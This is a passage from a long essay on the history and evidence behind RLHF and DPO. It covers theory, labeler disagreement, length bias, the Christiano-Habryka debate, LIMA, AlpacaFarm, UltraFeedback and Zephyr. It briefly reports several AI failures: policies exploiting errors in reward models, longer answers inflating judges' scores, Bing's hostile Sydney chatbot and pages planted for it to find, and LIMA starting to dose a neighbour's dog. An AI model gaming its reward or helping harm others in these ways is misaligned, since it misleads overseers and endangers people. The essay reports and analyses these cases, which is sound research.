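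Well-tuned PPO probably has a small advantage over DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons, and a larger one on tasks where a program can check the answers. Better data would help most academic groups more than either advantage.

### What the theorists proved

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied when RLHF should work in their January 2023 paper, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, and that people choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Under these assumptions, the usual way of fitting a reward model converges on the right weights as comparisons accumulate.

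But a good estimate of the reward can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose answer A has an estimated reward of 1.0, give or take 0.1, after many comparisons, and answer B has 1.3, give or take 0.8, after very few. A policy that maximises the estimate chooses B, whose estimate may be high only by luck. Zhu and colleagues proved that such a policy can fail in this way, and that a pessimistic rule, which uses the low end of each estimate's range, does better. In the example, the low ends are 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, so the pessimistic rule chooses A. Its guarantee holds only if the comparisons cover the kinds of answers that a good policy would give.

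The paper also helped to justify how Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had used their labelers' rankings. They had split each ranking into pairs, although pairs from the same ranking aren't independent. Zhu and colleagues showed that this still leads to the right reward, but that fitting the whole ranking at once makes better use of large amounts of data.

The pessimistic rule resembles the KL penalty, which also keeps the policy away from answers on which the reward model has little data. The theorem therefore does more to explain the existing method than to improve it. It also assumes that the features are known, which doesn't fit a language model because its features change during training. Theorists are still working on these problems in papers such as *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), which compares RLHF with DPO, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct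 Preference Optimization* (October 2026).

### Whose preferences?

A reward model combines the judgements of everyone who supplied comparisons, but it can give a higher score to the answer that is worse on average. Suppose 60% of labelers slightly prefer answer A, by 1 point on some scale of benefit, and 40% strongly prefer answer B, by 5 points. B is better on average by 1.4 points. If each labeler chooses the answer they prefer, though, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula scores A 0.41 higher.

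This is a voting problem, and social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision, has dealt with it since the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when a reward model has no information about who is choosing, it ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that favours options which beat many others on average. OpenAI had therefore chosen a voting rule without presenting it as one. No alternative would have been perfect, because the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

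DPO can be even less fair to a majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that if labelers disagree and the reference model is much more likely to give the minority's answer, the best policy under DPO may also give that answer more often. For this to happen when 60% of labelers prefer A to B and β is 0.1, the reference model would have to be at least 58 times as likely to give B as A. That is possible because language models often make one of two reasonable answers far more likely, but the proof concerns the worst case. Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that, with KTO's default settings, an update moves the policy towards the majority's answer.

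Measuring disagreement requires data about the people who judge. For the PRISM dataset (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models, whereas the preference data for InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors. Each PRISM participant also filled in a survey about their background and views, which researchers can link to their ratings. The choice of participants affected which models ranked highest.

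Researchers have proposed several responses, such as training separate reward models for different groups or letting users steer a model towards their own views. *MixDPO* (2026) models how strongly people hold their preferences. It cites both Arrow and economists' work on the demand for cars, where buyers also want different things. But even with a better statistical model, someone still has to decide which groups count and what to do when they disagree.

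### Criticisms and replies

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) collected the objections to the method in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They examined problems with the human judgements, the reward model and the policy, and separated those that better practice could fix, such as careless or unrepresentative labelers, from those they considered fundamental. The fundamental problems include that people can't judge very difficult work, that a convincing answer can easily mislead them, and that one reward can't represent a society whose members disagree. The researchers recommended combining RLHF with other safeguards.

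Removing the reward model doesn't avoid these problems. Xu and colleagues proved that any policy PPO could reach by exploiting an error in a fitted reward model would also minimise DPO's loss. Rafailov and colleagues had wondered whether a slight late decline in their dialogue results was a form of over-optimization.

Length bias is the easiest of the faults to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and still got most of the improvement that RLHF had produced over supervised fine-tuning. Some of the extra length may be useful, since longer answers often contain more information. But the result means a higher win rate is poor evidence that a model has learned anything subtle about what people want.

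Judges, including language models, have the same bias. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary was better, it chose DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, DPO won with 54%, closer to the 58% it got from people.

Researchers have made some progress on length bias. AlpacaEval 2 now adjusts for length, and SimPO's averaging weakens the link between an answer's length and its score. In Meng and colleagues' tests, the correlation between length and score was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with averaging. SimPO's answers were no shorter than DPO's, though, so a lower correlation doesn't necessarily make a model more concise.

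A deeper objection is that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argued that a choice between two answers leaves out the reasons behind it, and that people can have inconsistent preferences or preferences they would rather not have. They proposed that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects would agree on, much as a doctor or a lawyer has professional duties. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that preferences change with exposure and with what other people like, so they aren't a fixed target.

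Experiments support part of this objection. The 2017 method assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considered whether they instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best available. The two assumptions can favour different clips when a robot moves towards its goal but hasn't reached it. In 100 simulated tasks, the regret-based method recovered better reward functions, even though each method learned from judgements that fitted its own assumption.

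*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried teaching people to judge in the way an algorithm assumes. Their choices shifted towards the model they had learned about. This could make the data more useful, but it also means stated preferences depend partly on the instructions, as OpenAI found when its labelers rewarded copied summaries.

Defenders of RLHF can accept most of this objection. Christiano had always treated simple comparisons as a first step. A system of professional standards would also need someone to decide whether an answer met them, and one way to do that is to ask people to compare two answers against a written standard. So the objection is stronger against treating labelers' choices as the final goal than against collecting them.

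### What laboratories adopted

DPO spread quickly among companies that publish their models. Meta used PPO for Llama 2 but switched to DPO for Llama 3, whose models have up to 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less computing at that scale and produced models that followed instructions better. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training with DPO on a fixed dataset, then in rounds on the model's own answers. In December 2024, OpenAI also began offering DPO to customers fine-tuning its models.

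These developers often had to fix DPO first. Its loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so −1 for the preferred answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same loss of 0.47 as +2 and −3, even though the preferred answer has become less likely than it was at the start. Meta added a term that keeps training the model to predict the preferred answer. The Bielik developers used DPO-Positive, a variant that penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI divided DPO's log-ratios by answer length, an idea from SimPO, but kept the reference model.

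IPO, KTO and SimPO have had less visible influence as complete methods. The pessimistic rule from Zhu and colleagues has also had less visible influence, perhaps because the KL penalty already did a similar job. Dropping the value model proved more important, and laboratories later relied on similar algorithms to train models on problems with checkable answers.

Research on whose preferences should count has had little visible effect on the training methods companies describe in their technical reports. Anthropic came closest to applying it in 2023, when it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot and trained an experimental model on the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their training than they did in 2022, so they may use more of this research than outsiders can tell. But a company could adopt DPO by changing its training code,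 whereas using the research on disagreement among labelers would require it to collect data about them and decide openly whose views should prevail.

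## Did academics follow demonstrated results?

Published results probably explain why academics chose RLHF when they began training chat assistants, but those results don't explain very well why so many began in 2023. OpenAI had reported large gains on summaries in 2020 and on following instructions in March 2022, but most of the academic papers came after ChatGPT. Even then, it was hard for people outside OpenAI to tell how much of ChatGPT's quality came from RLHF. For most of 2022, many people who thought they were using a model trained with RLHF were using one that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

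One reason to think academics followed demonstrated results is that the effects were large. OpenAI's labelers preferred a small model trained with human feedback to one more than 100 times its size. A month after the InstructGPT paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported similar work at another laboratory, Anthropic. Researchers didn't need to care about AI safety to find this impressive, and a healthy field should adopt methods that work. People who work on RLHF still tell its history this way. *CAMEL* (2026), a paper on reward models, credits the standard three-stage recipe with "substantial gains on summarization and instruction following". On this view, specialists already knew that RLHF worked, and ChatGPT's release only spread that knowledge to everyone else.

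### Two years of quiet

The summarization results are the hardest evidence to reconcile with this view. They came out in September 2020, but academics wrote only about 70 papers on language models and human feedback from 2018 through 2022. If strong results were enough to draw academics in, the rise in papers should have started in 2021.

Academics may have believed the results but been unable to act on them, because they lacked the models and the money for labelers. The method also seems to need a good base model. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls trying it on language in mid-2017 with an older kind of neural network, and giving up because the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. He later expected that more ambitious methods, in which AI systems help people to judge, would work on the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he now thinks he was wrong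 by a factor of about 100 in model size. An academic who read the 2020 paper and had only small public models could reasonably have decided to wait.

The timing fits InstructGPT better than ChatGPT. If a project takes six months to a year, papers prompted by InstructGPT would have appeared between September 2022 and March 2023, so some of the papers from early 2023 were not prompted by ChatGPT. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, for example, released their theoretical paper in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. They had to state the problem, prove several theorems and run experiments, so they had probably started before ChatGPT's release.

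In the autumn term of 2022, when ChatGPT was either unreleased or very new, a Princeton University course also taught OpenAI's method in some detail, including where the 40 labelers came from and how the company had screened them. So the specialists had read the paper, as this explanation predicts. But the people who joined in 2023 were mostly new to language research, and there is little sign that they had been waiting to use InstructGPT's methods.

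### Which model had RLHF?

In 2022, outsiders could check OpenAI's claims by paying to use its models. Stanford researchers compared 30 language models for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), and OpenAI's best, text-davinci-002, ranked first for accuracy across their main tests. An Anthropic model also reached the top three, though it was less than a tenth the size of one of its rivals. These were the only two large models in the comparison trained to follow instructions, so the researchers concluded that instruction tuning brought broad advantages. They also warned that "very little is known" about how OpenAI had built its model.

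When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers in January 2022, it wrote that it had trained the models with RLHF. In a footnote, it added that the versions on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe later. Many people missed the footnote, or didn't make much of it, and assumed text-davinci-002 had been trained with RLHF.

OpenAI cleared this up late in 2022, in a list of its models for researchers. Only text-davinci-003 had gone through reinforcement learning. The company had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, including model outputs among the examples only if labelers had rated them 7 out of 7.

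| Model | Series | Training after next-word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | None |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Supervised, on written answers and top-rated outputs |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | None |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised, on written answers and top-rated outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF with PPO |

The mistake was widespread by then. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post, followed an essay by the same writer that had blamed RLHF in its title for text-davinci-002's tendency to return to the same few answers. After publishing the essay, the writer had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and no one had pointed out the error. In a later thread, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one person accused the company of deceiving readers for ten months and challenged others to name anyone who had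 avoided the mistake. Another replied that OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied, but that the confusion was easy to fall into and the company had done little to correct it, although individual researchers had.

The distinction is less clear than it looks in the table. Jan Leike told one forum user that the top-rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 was partly imitating RLHF's results. Human judgements also shaped both models, since people assigned the ratings. One commenter argued that imitating highly rated outputs is itself a form of reinforcement learning.

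Still, the mix-up weakens the claim that academics followed what they had seen to work. Many of them counted the best model they could try in 2022 as evidence for reinforcement learning, when it was evidence of how far supervised fine-tuning could go.

### A better base model

The base model caused a second confusion. OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a newer model trained on billions of lines of code as well as ordinary text. Few outsiders knew this until the company published its list. Anyone who compared text-davinci-002 with the original GPT-3 was therefore measuring the combined effect of the new base model and the fine-tuning.

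The Stanford results suggest that the base model mattered a lot. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, code-davinci-002 answered 52.1% correctly without instruction tuning. The tuned text-davinci-002 answered 35.0% correctly, and no other model scored above 16%. So the ability came from the base model, and tuning seems to have reduced it. The tests included worked examples in the prompt, which suits an untuned model, and a customer typing a bare question would probably have seen different results.

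Outsiders could best isolate the effect of the training method by comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, since both belonged to the GPT-3.5 series. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed the training data too.

In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University (2023) tested the supervised model, text-davinci-002, and the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, on nine kinds of language task. The RLHF model did about as well as the supervised one on most of them and worse at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When asked to identify laptop reviewers' opinions of particular features, without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 83.8% and text-davinci-002 scored 86.4%. The untuned base model scored 92.9%, but on only 100 samples. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF made answers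 more like a person's without making the model better at the tasks.

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* is more favourable to RLHF. With four labelled examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 classified 87.2% of 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops correctly, slightly fewer than text-davinci-002's 91.6%. Without examples, its accuracy was more than 30% higher than its predecessor's. It could also write rhyming verse, which text-davinci-002 mostly couldn't. Scale AI had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback, so it had an interest in the result, but it also reported as a fault that the new model's outputs were about 65% longer. When asked for a one-sentence summary, the new model wrote 42 words on average and the old one 23.

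These findings are compatible because RLHF made the model easier to use for people who just typed a request, but did little for researchers who had already learned to write good prompts. Most academic tests at the time came with examples, so they were poorly suited to detecting this improvement. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, and nearly all newcomers to ChatGPT typed bare requests.

### Christiano and Habryka

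In January 2023, people argued in the comments under Christiano's essay about how much RLHF had contributed. Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because imitation worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

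Oddly, one of RLHF's inventors was playing it down while a critic insisted on its power, but each had something at stake. Christiano, the inventor, was defending himself against the charge that RLHF had sped up dangerous technology, so a small commercial effect suited him. Habryka, the critic, had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and ChatGPT looked like proof.

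Christiano answered that the step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 had been real but modest. He gave more weight to other factors. OpenAI had improved the base model, trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users, and made it easy to access. The public also hadn't realised how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He thought a ChatGPT trained only on good written dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have made people notice the progress a little later.

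Habryka thought the claim about written dialogues was probably the crux. He argued that reinforcement learning can train a model towards anything people can score, whereas supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write the examples. That is especially awkward when the aim is to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that written examples give finer control over what a model does, though he conceded that supervised fine-tuning produces worse results. He thought earlier chatbots had failed because their underlying models were far weaker.

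Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Habryka pointed out that no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set it up, except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. DeepMind used RLHF for Sparrow, but Geoffrey Irving had moved there from OpenAI, so Sparrow isn't the independent example Habryka asked for. Christiano expected that John Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano also believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Habryka thought Schulman cared enough about safety that a forceful argument might have stopped him.

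The disagreement was partly about definitions. Habryka had guessed that ChatGPT led to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which Christiano called unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he was counting a world total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his guess amounted to an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he would probably agree with that. Neither had data to support these figures.

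Christiano has the stronger argument about the base model, since the mathematics scores show how much GPT-3.5 could do before any tuning. His claim that imitation works nearly as well is weaker, because InstructGPT had won about 73% of comparisons with a supervised model in OpenAI's own tests. But that supervised model had learned only from demonstrations, while text-davinci-002's training also used top-rated outputs, so the gap between the models OpenAI sold may have been smaller.

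### The argument over Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, soon became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka took this as new evidence and returned to the comments. If the guess was right, he wrote, a company could sell a product trained with RLHF but not one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

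Another commenter accepted Gwern's guess but concluded instead that Microsoft had probably done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA chatbot, also trained without RLHF, did not. Habryka thought this plausible but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, it would still fail far more spectacularly than ChatGPT.

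Sydney is poor evidence for either of them. The whole discussion relied on a guess about Microsoft's methods, and Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant pages for it to find. One participant did make a useful suggestion, guessing that RLHF has only a modest effect on the quality of a model's good answers and a larger effect on how often it gives bad ones. Gwern made the related point that a small gain in average accuracy on ordinary test questions does little to help a company predict what will happen when thousands of people try to make its chatbot misbehave.

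If that is right, RLHF could have made ChatGPT possible as a public product even if the academic benchmarks and Christiano's impression of a modest effect were both accurate. Outsiders couldn't have confirmed this in early 2023, because no one had published the relevant comparison.

### A thousand examples

The best-known experiment casting doubt on RLHF appeared in May 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), most of them at Meta, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from online forums and how-to sites, choosing popular, well-written answers. They wrote another 200 themselves and selected the last 50 from an academic collection.

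Crowdworkers then chose between LIMA's answer and another assistant's on 300 prompts, or called a tie. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues explained this with their "superficial alignment hypothesis," the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities from next-word prediction and that later training mostly teaches it which style to answer in. In its 2022 announcement, OpenAI had similarly described its own training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

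LIMA is good evidence for careful supervised fine-tuning but much weaker evidence against RLHF. The models it was compared with had different base models, so the 65% figure reflects the effect of LLaMA as well as that of the training examples. A direct test would have been to apply RLHF to LIMA, which the team never did. People also tend to prefer longer answers, and LIMA's training examples were long, partly because the team had excluded forum answers of under 1,200 characters.

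LIMA was also less reliable than you would expect from its win rates. In six of ten live conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges, although adding 30 example dialogues fixed most of this. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user proposed slipping something to a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and began to explain the dose. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that it was not as robust as a commercial product. The participant in the Bing argument had guessed roughly this pattern, with good answers about as good as any other model's but more bad ones.

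*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) gave evidence against the stronger version of the hypothesis. Researchers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model either on LIMA's 1,000 examples or on 1,000 examples of one task, such as school mathematics. The specialised examples produced much better results on that task. Later training can evidently do more than set a style, though this experiment too compared one kind of supervised fine-tuning with another.

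### AlpacaFarm's direct test

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), a group mainly at Stanford, ran the missing comparison in the same month. They wrote in *AlpacaFarm* that the news about text-davinci-002 had led some people to question whether reinforcement learning mattered. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 examples and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare the answers it gave to another 10,000 instructions. They then used several methods to train copies of the model on those comparisons. Crowdworkers compared each version's answers to 805 instructions with text-davinci-003's.

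| Version of LLaMA 7B | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| Further imitation of the preferred answers | 37.9% |
| Imitation of answers the reward model scored highest | 45.7% |
| Best of 1,024 answers, chosen by the reward model | 50.7% |
| RLHF with PPO | 55.1% |

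Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly four fifths of the total improvement, and adding more examples didn't help, much as LIMA would predict. PPO then raised the win rate against a common opponent from 44.3% to 55.1%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the PPO model should beat the supervised one about 61% of the time, which is a clear advantage but smaller than the 73% OpenAI had found for InstructGPT.

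The fourth row is the most relevant to the two OpenAI models. Its model was trained to imitate the answers people preferred, which is roughly how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, and it did worse than the model it started from. PPO did far better using the same comparisons. However, OpenAI kept only outputs with a perfect rating, while this method kept the better of any two answers, even when both were poor.

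Answer length again makes the result hard to interpret. PPO more than doubled the average length of the answers, and the judges liked longer ones. The small PPO model even scored higher than ChatGPT, beating text-davinci-003 in 55.1% of comparisons to ChatGPT's 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues attributed this to having told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. They said they couldn't tell how much of PPO's gain came from better facts or reasoning and how much from style.

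The same project also offered researchers a cheap substitute for crowdworkers. It used OpenAI's language models to compare responses for about a fiftieth of the price, and reversed a quarter of their judgements to imitate human inconsistency. When models were trained on human judgements or these noisy ones, their win rate peaked and then fell, as OpenAI had seen with summaries, but this decline did not seem to occur with clean judgements from GPT-4. Training methods ranked in nearly the same order whether people or the simulated judges supplied the feedback.

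Later research suggests that training on comparisons improves models, but that rather little of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, for example, the choice of comparisons mattered far more than the choice between PPO and DPO. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly compared methods of learning from preferences, and has less often examined whether to use them at all. *CAMEL* refers to substantial gains but cites OpenAI's 2020 and 2022 papers for them, so it shows what researchers now take for granted and adds no new measurement.

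### Experiments and a public demonstration

Academics took up RLHF before most of this evidence existed. RLHF was already spreading by March 2023, but LIMA, AlpacaFarm and DPO did not appear until May. Anyone who took up RLHF in the first months of that year was relying on papers from the laboratories that had built it, or on their own experience of ChatGPT.

The InstructGPT paper compared training methods on the same base model, so a careful reader could see what RLHF had added. But few people read it, and almost no one outside the large laboratories could repeat the experiment. ChatGPT reached millions of people, who could test it with their own questions and didn't have to trust labelers' judgments. But they couldn't tell how much RLHF had contributed, because the base model, training data, interface and price had all changed at once.

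Most people connected ChatGPT to RLHF through OpenAI's launch post, which said that the company had used the same methods as for InstructGPT. ChatGPT persuaded researchers that something had worked, and they learned what to study from the earlier InstructGPT paper. The published results therefore contributed to the wave of academic research. They also explain why academics worked on reward models and PPO rather than dialogue data or chat interfaces.

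The reaction to LIMA suggests that experiments alone didn't determine what researchers worked on. In May 2023, a researcher who considered only published evidence had good reason to wonder whether RLHF was worth the effort. Two months later Meta, where most of the LIMA team worked, released Llama 2, whose training included PPO, and researchers kept publishing papers on human feedback. DPO is an exception, since it spread quickly partly because the experiments were good.

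Results therefore probably explain a small rise in research that would have happened without ChatGPT, and the choice of method afterwards. They explain much less of the jump in 2023. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have been almost as popular if OpenAI had trained it on written dialogues alone. In that case, the InstructGPT paper would have been just as convincing, but most of the newcomers would probably have worked on supervised fine-tuning.

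## Did academics follow open datasets, models and software?

Free data, models and software influenced what kind of RLHF research academics did, but they don't explain why so many academics started in 2023. Anyone could download human comparisons and working RLHF code from 2020 and a fairly capable language model from 2021, yet few academics combined them. The resources that made it cheap for a small group to train a good chat model on comparisons came out in October 2023, after the number of papers had already jumped.

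### What was free before ChatGPT

OpenAI published its comparisons of summaries in September 2020. In April 2022, Anthropic published the comparisons behind its early assistant, which researchers call HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"). The other widely used collections came after ChatGPT. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of pairs in most of them.

| Dataset | Public from | Pairs of answers | Who judged |
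|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | September 2020 | 92,858 | Contractors |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF, helpful part | April 2022 | 118,263 | Contractors |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Early 2023 | About 385,000 | Reddit users, by voting |
| OpenAssistant | April 2023 | 17,966 | Volunteers |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 340,025 | GPT-4 |

The Stanford figure comes from the dataset's creators. They compared two replies to the same Reddit post and treated the one with more votes as preferred, but only if it was newer, because older replies have had longer to collect votes.

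Code was available even earlier. OpenAI published the code for its 2019 experiments. In 2020 Leandro von Werra, who later joined Hugging Face, started TRL, a library for training language models with PPO. In June 2021 the research collective EleutherAI released GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, almost as many as OpenAI's largest summarizer had.

From mid-2021, a university group could have tried to repeat OpenAI's summarization work with free data, free code and a free model of about the right size. Hardly anyone did, judging by how few papers on human feedback appeared before 2023, so free resources were not enough to draw many academics into the field.

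The test was imperfect because the resources were still poor. Von Werra had designed the early TRL for GPT-2, a much smaller model than GPT-J. Few university groups could afford the computing that OpenAI had used to fine-tune its larger summarizer. GPT-J could summarize a Reddit post, but it wouldn't have made a convincing assistant.

Two better libraries came out in October 2022. RL4LMs, from the Allen Institute for AI, let researchers try reinforcement learning on a range of standard language tasks, and trlX, from CarperAI, could handle much larger models than GPT-2. ChatGPT followed within weeks, so no one can tell whether the libraries would have attracted many academics on their own. But their developers must have started work before ChatGPT, quite possibly because of InstructGPT. The libraries are therefore better evidence that published results attracted specialists than that software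 attracted them.

Researchers did use the older resources once they had a reason to. In May 2023 Rafailov and colleagues tested a new training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), on OpenAI's summary data and Anthropic's conversation data, starting from a summarizer that someone else had trained with the trlX library. They didn't need to hire labelers to test it because OpenAI and Anthropic had already paid for the human comparisons in those datasets.

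### LLaMA and Alpaca

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. The files leaked soon afterwards. Even the smallest version, which was small enough for many university machines, had been trained on a trillion tokens. That was several times what standard advice recommended for its size, and it made the model good enough to be worth studying. According to *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), LLaMA "opened the doors" to a wide range of research after ChatGPT's release.

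Stanford researchers released Alpaca on March 13. They had text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions with answers and trained the smallest LLaMA model to imitate them, for less than $600 in total. Training Alpaca involved no comparisons of answers and no reinforcement learning. Other groups soon built similar assistants, such as Vicuna and Koala, from conversations with ChatGPT and other existing data.

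Most people who worked with LLaMA started with supervised fine-tuning. Lambert recalls that many developers at the time doubted they needed RLHF, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common saying. He writes that the doubt lasted longest among open groups, which couldn't afford to buy comparisons.

LLaMA made supervised fine-tuning much easier than RLHF, so if academics mainly follow free materials, it should have drawn them away from RLHF. It probably did draw many away, but papers on human feedback still multiplied in 2023. Yet Cui and colleagues described learning from feedback as "scarcely used in open-source models", which they attributed mainly to a lack of data. Much of the early academic work was probably theory, criticism and small experiments, with few researchers training chat assistants for other people to use.

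LLaMA was still close to necessary for research like that of Dubois and colleagues, who needed a model that they could train themselves and that followed instructions well enough for crowdworkers to compare its answers. OpenAI didn't let outsiders run reinforcement learning on its models, and the free models before LLaMA were much weaker. Theorists and robotics researchers didn't need a model like LLaMA.

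Software for the full three-stage method also improved after ChatGPT. Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat in April 2023 and claimed it could train a model with 13 billion parameters in nine hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. Software had become much less of an obstacle for groups that already had comparisons.

### GPT-4 in place of labelers

Cui and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, got around the shortage of comparisons by having GPT-4 judge the answers. They gathered 63,967 instructions from six public collections and sent each to four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to Alpaca. It included strong and weak versions of the same model family, so that a reward model couldn't learn to equate one family's style with a good answer.

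GPT-4 then scored the four answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored all four together, which made the scores more consistent, and had to give a reason for each score. This produced 255,864 scored answers, which other researchers could pair however they liked.

Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4's scores and tested it on four collections of human comparisons to see whether the scores matched human preferences. On average, 66.8% of the model's choices were the answer people preferred. Adding human comparisons to the training data raised this to 71.0%, but three of the four tests came from the same collections as the added data. On the fourth, a set of OpenAI comparisons the model hadn't trained on, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The human data seem to have helped mostly with judgements like those they contained.

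In their later comparison of DPO and PPO, Ivison and colleagues tried to find out why UltraFeedback worked so well. They made three sets of 10,000 prompts, with answers from the strongest, middling and weakest models in the pool, and training on each gave similar results. GPT-4's choice of the better answer seems to have mattered more than the quality of the answers. A varied mix of prompts also helped.

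Many of the free datasets of 2023 passed on what commercial models had learned, including what they had learned from OpenAI's labelers. This weakens the case that free resources were a separate reason academics followed. UltraFeedback was free to download, but its makers could build it only because OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4. Alpaca's examples likewise came from text-davinci-003.

### How DPO spread

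Rafailov and colleagues posted the DPO paper and code in May 2023. Lambert writes that for months no one used DPO to train a model that had a clear impact, and that this changed that autumn, when Zephyr and Tülu 2 appeared.

Tunstall and colleagues, at Hugging Face, built Zephyr in October, mostly from parts released in the previous few months. They started with Mistral 7B, which a French company had just released, and fine-tuned it with supervised learning on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written. They then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, taking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and one of the other three at random as rejected. They trained with TRL, and each experiment typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, or at most 64 GPU-hours. OpenAI's larger summarizer took about 7,700 GPU-hours in 2020, although on older and slower GPUs.

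The finished Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten. The largest Llama 2 chat model, ten times Zephyr's size and trained by Meta with RLHF on a great many human comparisons, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers against those of text-davinci-003, Zephyr won 90.6% of the time and the Llama 2 model won 92.7%.

A month later, in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Zephyr's settings to train Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They expected to need different settings at that size and were surprised that training stayed stable. They called the resulting models Tülu 2. The table below shows the effect of adding DPO after supervised fine-tuning.

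| Model | MT-Bench before DPO | MT-Bench after | AlpacaEval before DPO | AlpacaEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, with one pass of DPO | 6.64 | 7.00 | 85.7% | 86.1% |
| Tülu 2, 7B | 6.30 | 6.27 | 73.9% | 85.1% |
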